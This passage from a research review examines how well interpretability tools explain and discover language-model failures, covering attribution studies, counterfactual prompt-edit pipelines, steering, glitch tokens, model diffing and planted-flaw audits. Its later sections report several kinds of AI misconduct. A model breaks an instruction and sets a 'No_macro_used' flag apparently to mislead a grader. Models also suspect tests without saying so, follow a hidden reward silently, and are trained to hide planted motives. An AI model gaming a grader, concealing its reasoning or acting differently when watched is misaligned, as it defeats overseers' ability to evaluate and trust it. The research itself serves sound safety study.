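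They ran all of EvalPlus and random samples of the other three, so nobody chose a failure because it looked interesting or easy to analyze. They also had the models always pick the most likely token, which makes every failure repeatable.

Their method explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a particular right one. It starts from the difference

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

where ℓ is the logit, the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers then divide this difference among the tokens of the input. Each token's share is approximately

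R ≈ h · ∂Δℓ/∂h

where h is the token's activation and the gradient ∂Δℓ/∂h, which they adjust to cope with the non-linear parts of the model, measures how quickly the difference changes as the activation changes. A token with a positive share pushes the model towards the mistake, and one with a negative share pushes it towards the right answer.

In one IFEval task, the user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in Shakespearean style and without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, when writing "and" instead would have complied with the instruction. A heatmap of the shares showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed this model away from the comma, though it clearly had in the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues call the smallest model's failure "underweighting relevant tokens", and it was the most common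 pattern on all four benchmarks.

When the heatmap was uninformative, they built an attribution graph that shows how the shares pass from token to token through the layers. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, these use no learned features or replacement model, so they can handle GAIA2's prompts, which average more than 12,000 tokens. The drawback is that each node stands for everything the model represents at one token in one layer.

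### Four failures in five drop out

To analyse a failure, the researchers first had to find the two tokens. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token in the answer, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then searched the failing model's ten most likely alternatives to the wrong token for one that would restore a correct answer. If there was none, they tried the alternatives of a larger Qwen3 model and then their own judgement. Finally, they required Δℓ to be above 1, meaning the model favoured the wrong token over the right one by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

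| Benchmark | Failures | No wrong token identified | No repairing token identified | Survived all filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The other excluded failures were answers that never ended and pairs below the Δℓ threshold. With those included, the published percentages for IFEval, GAIA2 and MATH add up to between 102 and 107, so they are approximate. About 196 of the 926 failures, or 21%, remained.

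On three of the benchmarks, the most common reason for excluding a failure was that no single replacement token could repair it. Correcting one word often isn't enough for a very small model to recover, and some answers go wrong gradually. The remaining failures therefore depend on one decisive token, which also makes them suited to the attribution graphs in published case studies. Random sampling kept the researchers' preferences from biasing the choice of failures, but the method's requirements biased it in a similar way.

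The researchers considered relaxing the requirement. For 12 failures, they swapped the repairing token for three other plausible alternatives, and on average 7.5 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same. But each of those failures already had a pair of tokens to compare, so the test doesn't show what attribution would reveal about a failure without one.

They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2, because the first error is harder to locate when a model revises its own reasoning. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval failures, the annotations stayed the same for 16. Reasoning may matter more on harder tasks than on IFEval's short instructions.

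### How many of the survivors attribution explained

Two researchers examined the remaining failures by hand and sorted them by whether a clear cause was visible in the heatmap, only in the graph, or in neither. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone showed a clear cause in most cases. On MATH, a substantial fraction of failures went unexplained.

The counts behind their agreement statistics give a rough share of failures they treated as explained: 18 of 21 on IFEval (86%), 12 of 19 on EvalPlus (63%) and 5 of 16 on MATH (31%). A later round on EvalPlus gave 24 of 34 (71%). There is no such count for GAIA2. These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the survival rates, which imply about 145 surviving failures on the three benchmarks, while an appendix describes the full set as 57.

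The judgements were fairly subjective. Before the annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval failures, 50% of the MATH failures and 47% of the EvalPlus failures. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus failures.

"Explained" here also means only that a person could make sense of the failure's heatmap or graph, which is a weaker standard than identifying a cause that survives an intervention. The researchers ran one causal test, on 60 randomly selected failures from all four benchmarks. They masked input tokens in order of influence, starting with the most influential, until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. But the random sample presumably included some failures that the annotators could not explain, so the 100% success rate suggests that the test is easy to pass. A simpler gradient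 method needed 3.7 tokens and still succeeded in 97% of cases.

Results were worst on MATH because its failures often involved calculation. In one problem, the model had to work out 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. It wrote "1.4" and then ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. The error came from arithmetic inside the model, not from any word in the prompt, and a graph that adds up all the activity at each token can't show that arithmetic. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

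Yet MATH failures were about twice as likely as the others to pass the filters. A wrong digit is easy to locate and has an obvious replacement, but that doesn't make it easy to explain. These failures are an exception to the pattern in the invented example, where the bugs easiest for researchers to attempt were also the easiest to explain.

Multiplying the two rates largely removes the differences between benchmarks. Attribution explained roughly 18% of all IFEval failures, 13% of those on MATH and 12% of those on EvalPlus, or about 15% of the three combined. The project page for *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reports meaningful patterns "in the majority of cases", which is true only of the failures that survived the filters. The method's success rate on all failures from the three benchmarks could be anywhere from about 15%, if it would have explained none of the discarded failures,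 to about 92%, if it would have explained all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range much would require testing the method on failures that have no repairing token.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues, whose guessing test cast doubt on what an NLA had added to published explanations, took their cases from conversations instead of benchmarks. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 9% come from other datasets in which a model has tools or special instructions.

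The pipeline starts by sampling 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. One prompt was a request to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9.

The next step is screening. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt, rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5, and forwards anything that scores at least 3. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. Here, the question was roughly whether the response treats "max" as the upper limit. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the same question to every response for the rest of the investigation, and it found the mistake in 26 of the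 30 responses.

An investigating agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.6, then runs counterfactual tests. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. For evaluation data, it typically runs 10 to 15 such tests per behaviour, including some meant to rule out rival explanations.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
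| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The mistake fell to 1 response in 30 when the parameters were called a and b. Other names that suggest limits also produced it often, and the rest of the script made little difference. The agent concluded that the pair of names had caused Gemma's mistake.

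In the last step, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation on a scale from 1 to 10. For evaluation data, CHIVE keeps investigations with an average score of at least 8 over five judgements.

The randomNum explanation is convincing but incomplete. The agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, and rejected the idea because the mistake persisted when the prompt asked Gemma to find bugs. But that request halved the error rate, so something besides the names affects whether Gemma gets the range right. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat CHIVE's written explanations as ground truth, and base their evaluation only on the measured effects of the edits.

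CHIVE also locates causes only in the prompt. It doesn't show what inside Gemma lets the parameter names override the arithmetic, or what in its training led to this. A programmer could still use the result immediately by renaming the parameters.

The method's great advantage is scale. An investigation costs about $1.90, and 4,714 prompts produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma. Other researchers have already run the pipeline on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with two further sets of 2,000 WildChat prompts (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, 2026).

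### Whether reading activations helped

Karvonen and colleagues had measured thousands of effects, so they could test whether interpretability tools help an investigator find the cause of a natural behaviour. From each investigation they took up to two edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that changed it by at most 15. They gave the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a description of one edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 points.

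One version of the predictor had only the transcript. The others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen edit that works than to one that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the Gemma test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

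| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned step by step before answering.

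The researchers tried to rule out poor use of the tools. They allowed Claude Opus 4.8 two, five or ten calls per prediction, and let the NLA and the SAE return results for 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. Across these settings, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was clearly different from zero. Predictions also didn't improve when the researchers gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts, so that it could not miss the useful ones, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool.

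The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes improved its predictions. In one conversation, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The edit removed the surrounding signs of decompilation and left only the fragment. From the transcript alone, the predictor judged that Gemma's explanation depended on those signs. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation and mentioned nothing specific to decompilers, so the predictor correctly switched to judging that Gemma had memorised the association.

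In another conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The change actually eliminated the behaviour. With only the transcript, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer because the name appeared nowhere else.

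The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for three. Looser hints appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, so they were somewhat informative. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, which suggests they added almost nothing useful to what was already in the transcript.

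*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) acknowledges this result but argues that work on activations can still complement a model's written reasoning by identifying the internal representations through which a change to the prompt takes effect. It also reports that reconstructing an activation more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. NLAs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so a better-trained NLA might still omit what matters to the behaviour.

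### How far the null result extends

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and steering the model would nearly do so. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a researcher could do by forming a hypothesis with a tool and then checking it with an intervention, as researchers did in most of the published case studies. It also didn't include attribution graphs, which researchers used for four of the eight published bugs. The connections between features might reveal causes that are missing from activations.

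Anyone with access to the model could also check the cause of every behaviour in the test by editing the prompt, so answering these questions doesn't require an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues explain in their blog post about the work that Anthropic typically uses these tools in its system cards where no such check is available, for example to investigate whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The behaviours in system cards also tend to be more sophisticated than misreading a function, and the model may represent them more distinctly.

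In a note on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks, one of the researchers, said that the test was fair and the result was a reason to consider the tools less useful and reliable, but that the test didn't address the strongest case for them. That case concerns behaviour that researchers can't easily study from the outside. For example, to find out whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it suspected it was being tested, they would need a scenario that was both realistic and safe, which is very hard to build.

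A reader of the post suggested that many of the behaviours might come from simple correlations in the training data, with little intermediate processing for a tool to detect. If so, the tools might do better on failures that involve planning or deception. This is possible, but the answer is much harder to check in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that causal claims based on the tools' output should count only as "suggestive evidence".

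### What CHIVE leaves out

CHIVE's cases are far less selected than those in published case studies, but they are not a random sample of model failures. Some are harmless oddities rather than failures. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to write a story about two shows from a list, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, mainly because that show came first.

The most important restriction is that a behaviour must occur in at least 30% of responses to a prompt. A mistake that occurs in 1% of responses has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 samples, and if it does appear, CHIVE discards it. The evaluation also counts an edit as successful only if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 points, so an edit to a prompt where the behaviour occurs 30% of the time can succeed only by making it more common. Karvonen and colleagues would like to include rarer behaviours, but would need many more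 responses per experiment to measure them.

The pipeline also favours short exchanges, because it excludes WildChat-mixture transcripts over 8,000 characters and cuts ordinary responses off at 500 tokens. The mixture therefore leaves out most failures that build up over a long conversation or series of agent actions. Screening also introduces the researchers' preferences. An early version of the screen flagged too many dull and similar behaviours, so they repeatedly revised its instructions and examples after reading what it flagged.

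A behaviour then enters the evaluation data only if the agent's investigation finds a cause that satisfies the judge. This resembles a journal that publishes only successful explanations, but here the filter affects which questions the researchers asked about the tools, not whether they reported the answers.

Three more filters apply to the individual edits. A model judge removes edits with a vague cause, such as a combination of story elements that makes a model favour a certain name for a character. The second filter removes edits whose effects disappear when an agent makes the same edit in slightly different words, and the third removes edits that changed several things at once. Applying these filters and balancing the numbers of successful and unsuccessful edits reduced the cases for Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294.

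The requirement for a concrete cause removed the most cases, and it removed the largest share from the most capable model in the study. After this filter and the balancing, 33% of cases remained for Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 46% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to capable models having fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. If that trend continues, a collection of clearly explainable failures will represent the best current models less well than it represents Gemma.

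The null result doesn't depend on these three filters, since the tools also gave no benefit on the full set of 4,433 Gemma cases. Even on the vaguer cases from Qwen3-8B, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.822 from the transcript alone, and a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained on tens of thousands of edits and their outcomes reached 0.848. But removing the later filters doesn't restore behaviours that CHIVE discarded for being rare or never adequately explained, and looking inside the model might be most useful for those.

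### Attempts to correct every missed hazard

Another way to avoid hand-picking is to choose a set of test cases in advance and try to repair every mistake the model makes on them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. Basu, a physician, had written 132 of these, and the other 12 came from real patient messages.

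The errors were the hazards a model missed, and the researchers did not select them for being easy to explain or correct. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model, missed 79. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of more than 33,000 named medical concepts, missed 93. The researchers tried to correct all of these errors but reported results only for the 85 in the cases Basu had written.

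The study tested four approaches, one in Steerling-8B and three in Qwen. The Steerling-8B approach raised or lowered the concepts associated with a hazard. In Qwen, one approach amplified SAE features associated with hazards, and the other two pushed the model's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. These two are called activation patching in one layer and truthfulness steering in the next, but their formulas are the same, so the study compares three kinds of intervention. For each approach, the table gives the reported result with the most corrections.

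| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling-8B, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering in Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards, far fewer than the successful repairs in published case studies would lead a reader to expect. It also had an advantage, because the researchers calculated the direction of the push from the same cases they tested it on. The corrections in Steerling-8B were no better than those from random interference. Setting the hazard concepts near the top of the range seen when the model detected a hazard corrected 19 cases. Switching those concepts off corrected 17, which shouldn't happen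 if they worked as labelled.

The SAE's complete lack of effect may be due more to this SAE than to the method. Basu and colleagues trained it from scratch on only 62,662 activations, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at each token. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but amplifying random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

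Basu and colleagues also argue that Qwen had nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards and failed to act on it, since a probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe already scored 0.96 in the first of the model's 28 layers and so may mostly have responded to the wording. Basu wrote most of the hazardous cases, and most of the harmless ones were real messages from patients, so a classifier that could only distinguish Basu's writing from a patient's would have sorted 80% of the cases correctly.

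About half of the original errors also turned out to be scoring mistakes. The researchers decided whether a model had detected a hazard by searching its answer for phrases such as "call your doctor". Qwen often gave the right advice in other words, for instance by telling the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. When the researchers improved the search, the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

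Basu and colleagues point out that the scoring was the same before and after an intervention, so it shouldn't favour one method over another. But Qwen may have already detected some of the 19 hazards that truthfulness steering appeared to correct, in which case the intervention changed only its wording. The proportion of real errors that steering corrected could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

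## Failures that interpretability tools found before anyone else

People discovered all eight bugs with published explanations through something a model wrote. The criticism that researchers look only where it is easiest to look, known as the streetlight effect, would be weaker if interpretability tools also revealed failures that nobody had noticed. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit the serious failures that behavioural testing handles badly.

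A convincing example has to meet four conditions: nobody had identified the failure before, the tool revealed it, an independent method confirmed it, and it was present in a released model. Independent confirmation is needed because some tools give plausible results even on random networks. The model should be a released one because a researcher's own experimental model may have faults that a developer would have caught.

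| Failure | Nobody had identified it | Tool brought it to light | Independent confirmation | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier relies on a source tag | Yes | Yes | Yes, by removing and adding tags | No, a research model |
| Aeroplane classifier relies on padding | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the padding | No, the researchers' own |
| Glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by prompting | Yes |
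| Unspoken suspicion of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly | Yes | Indirect | Yes |
| Unspoken reasoning about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview | Partly | Yes | Only in a different model | No, seen during training |

Only the glitch tokens clearly pass all four.

### A watermark on pictures of horses

The best-known early example comes from image recognition. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier that scored well on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They used a method that divides the classifier's score for an image, f(x), among the parts of that image:

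Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

where Rₚ is the share that belongs to pixel p. A heatmap of these shares shows which parts of the picture counted most.

For some pictures of horses, the classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, away from the horse. That corner contained a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers then tested the tag's effect in two ways that didn't depend on the heatmap being right. When they cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

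The benchmark's photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses often carried a copyright watermark. The test pictures had the watermarks too, so accuracy scores could not have exposed the classifier's reliance on them. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

The tag may have been an easy case, because a bright spot in an empty corner looks wrong to anyone. The blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' tests were less obvious.

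Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. They made heatmaps for all the pictures in a class and grouped similar heatmaps, so that a person could review a few groups instead of thousands of images. The horse pictures fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the other two.

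The same procedure revealed a fault in another neural network. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which was usually plain blue because the aeroplanes were in the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. This is good evidence that a tool can find a fault nobody suspected, although the researchers had introduced this one themselves when they fine-tuned the network.

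VGG16-TV, a ready-made image classifier, has a similar shortcut. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the model uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. But earlier researchers had already reported the watermarks and warned that classifiers might rely on them.

### Strings that break a language model

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a previously undocumented failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They were clustering tokens by their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input) when they noticed some odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Prompts containing these strings made the models behave erratically, and one model reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3's answers vary even at temperature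 zero.

Anyone could confirm the failure by typing one of the strings. ChatGPT seemed to have the problem too until about 14 February, when Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI had apparently patched it. A user might have found such a string by chance, but would have had little reason to suspect there were many more.

The failure occurs because developers usually create a language model's list of tokens from one collection of text and then train the model on another. A username that is common in the first collection can get its own token but hardly appear in the second, so the model never learns how to use it.

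*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this accidental discovery into a systematic search for signs of missing training in a model's weights. Some models have separate embedding tables for reading and writing tokens. In these models, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays small or shrinks towards zero, so Land and Bartolo looked for unusually small embeddings.

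Other models use one table for both purposes. Training then pushes every token that is never the right answer in much the same direction. For these models, they calculated

d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

where e is the embedding of the token under examination and u is the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. A small d means that the token resembles the unused ones.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting. Each prompt contained repetitive text that would make a model very likely to produce the tested token if it were normal. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 32 of 639 tested tokens in Llama 2 70B, 462 of 2,540 in Llama 3 70B, and 2,047 of 2,968 in Qwen1.5 72B Chat. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer as GPT-2, but not in GPT-2.

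For the open model OLMo, they also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens. It confirmed 191, and searching only the top 2% would have found 175 of them (92%). Published explanations of bugs have no comparable figure, because nobody knows how many failures the researchers missed.

The search also found that Google's Gemma models had tokens for web-page tags that ordinary text could never produce. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

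The search could be this thorough because the failure has a known cause with a simple signature and a model has a limited number of tokens to check. The same search will not find failures with other causes. The confirmed failures also vary in importance. A model's inability to repeat an obscure string may never affect a user, but it matters more if an attacker uses the string to get around the model's safeguards, which Land and Bartolo consider possible.

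### Suspicions that Claude did not voice

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic already knew that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes said it suspected it was being tested, and the NLA output suggested that the model also suspected this in transcripts where it did not say so.

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model classified at least one of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97% of them.

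By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten sets, it never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

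Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction.

Researchers first compared tests with real use. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, their measure of test awareness flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. They then took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched prompt, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Adding it increased measured awareness on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.

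The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results make it likely that the NLA detects something related to tests, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting a prompt changes its style, so an NLA that only described style would also mention tests less often. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can represent a familiar format without believing that its current task is a test. Steering is less open to this objection, but the researchers derived the steering direction from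 a statement about testing, so the NLA may partly have described what they had added.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. If each description mentioned a test independently with probability p, the share of transcripts flagged would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

and p would need to be only about 0.6% to produce the 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified. (Mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts, in which case the average would be higher.) On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude voiced suspicions, so it clearly missed some. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands, and even tokens next to a voiced suspicion often gave no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing tests or conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

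They also acknowledge that simpler methods might work, such as asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that the NLA finds suspicions that a follow-up question would miss.

A firmer check would need a model whose belief leaves a visible sign. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents so that it would output a marker when it believed it was being evaluated, then trained it not to state that belief. They could then compare a tool's readings with the marker. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the training worked, and a belief that researchers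 have tied to a marker may be easier to detect than one that arose without such training.

Anthropic reported a second case from its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model was instructed not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who read the script could see that the model had broken the instruction. The NLA's descriptions added a possible motive, because they presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

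The published evidence for this kind of hidden reasoning comes from a toy experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula rewarding even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference, which made odd answers more common. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a reward without saying so, but it doesn't confirm the motive in the macro case.

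### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer who wants to find unknown failures can't read every activation. Model diffing narrows the search to the differences between two models, usually the same model before and after training. One method uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns a shared dictionary of features for both models. Researchers can then list the features found in only one of them. Another method continues training an existing SAE on the new model and tracks which features change.

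*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) lists several such methods and notes that crosscoders have revealed interesting signals from chat training. But a feature that is new after training is not necessarily a failure, because developers train models in order to change them. Most differences are likely to be intended or harmless, and someone has to work out which of the rest lead to bad behaviour.

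Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) aims at bad behaviour more directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that rare failures are hard to catch before release, and that users often find them afterwards. Its method exaggerates whatever training changed. For each possible next token, it calculates

ℓ(amplified) = ℓ(after) + α[ℓ(after) − ℓ(before)]

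where ℓ is the token's logit and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose that training raised the odds of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the amplified odds would be about one in 100 if nothing else had changed, and a few hundred samples would probably reveal the problem. The method compares the models' outputs instead of their activations, so it counts as interpretability only in a broad sense. Researchers would still need to check that the original model ever produces what the amplified one does.

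Amplification is a promising way to search for rare failures because nobody has to guess what has gone wrong. But it can't reveal a failure that both versions of a model share, and outsiders rarely have access to both versions of a commercial model. Tracing the source of a difference requires even more access. According to Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, Goodfire needed preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes to study what preference training had taught Olmo 3.

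Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses ChatGPT's sycophantic update to argue that developers need to see what training changes inside a model. Users exposed that failure, so the example illustrates the need for interpretability tools better than it illustrates what they can do now.

### Why planted flaws are a weak substitute

Confirmed discoveries of natural failures are rare, so researchers often test their tools on planted flaws, where they can count successes. But whoever planted a flaw already knew about it, so finding it doesn't count as discovering a failure before anyone else. The investigator also usually knows that there is something to find.

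Knowing about the flaw can also help researchers set up the tool. Investigators who used an NLA without access to the training data identified the hidden motivation of Anthropic's chocolate-recipe variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The researchers had trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for the variant's biases. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone investigating an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose.

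In a broader test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, it trained one model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and another on documents that described it. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

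An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. This standard is generous because a developer investigating an unknown flaw would have no answer key to show which of the ten guesses was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. Another model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Tools that did use the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

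One model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. An agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but two tools that don't use the model's internals each succeeded in 15 of 16. The result is therefore not a clear success for interpretability. The researchers had also developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so it doesn't cleanly test how the SAE would do on an unfamiliar flaw.

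Tools could also make the agent do worse by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. A search for unknown failures would suffer even more from this problem, because nobody could tell afterwards which leads were false.

### Traces of the training method

A more basic worry is that a tool may detect the way researchers planted a flaw instead of the flaw itself. Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with planted behaviours, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of random text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

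δ = h(after) − h(before)

When the researchers translated δ into tokens, between 20 and 80% of the top results were relevant to the training, even though the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Adding δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cakes in response to unrelated requests.

An agent that saw the activation differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The agent with the activation differences still reached 82% without any prompts.

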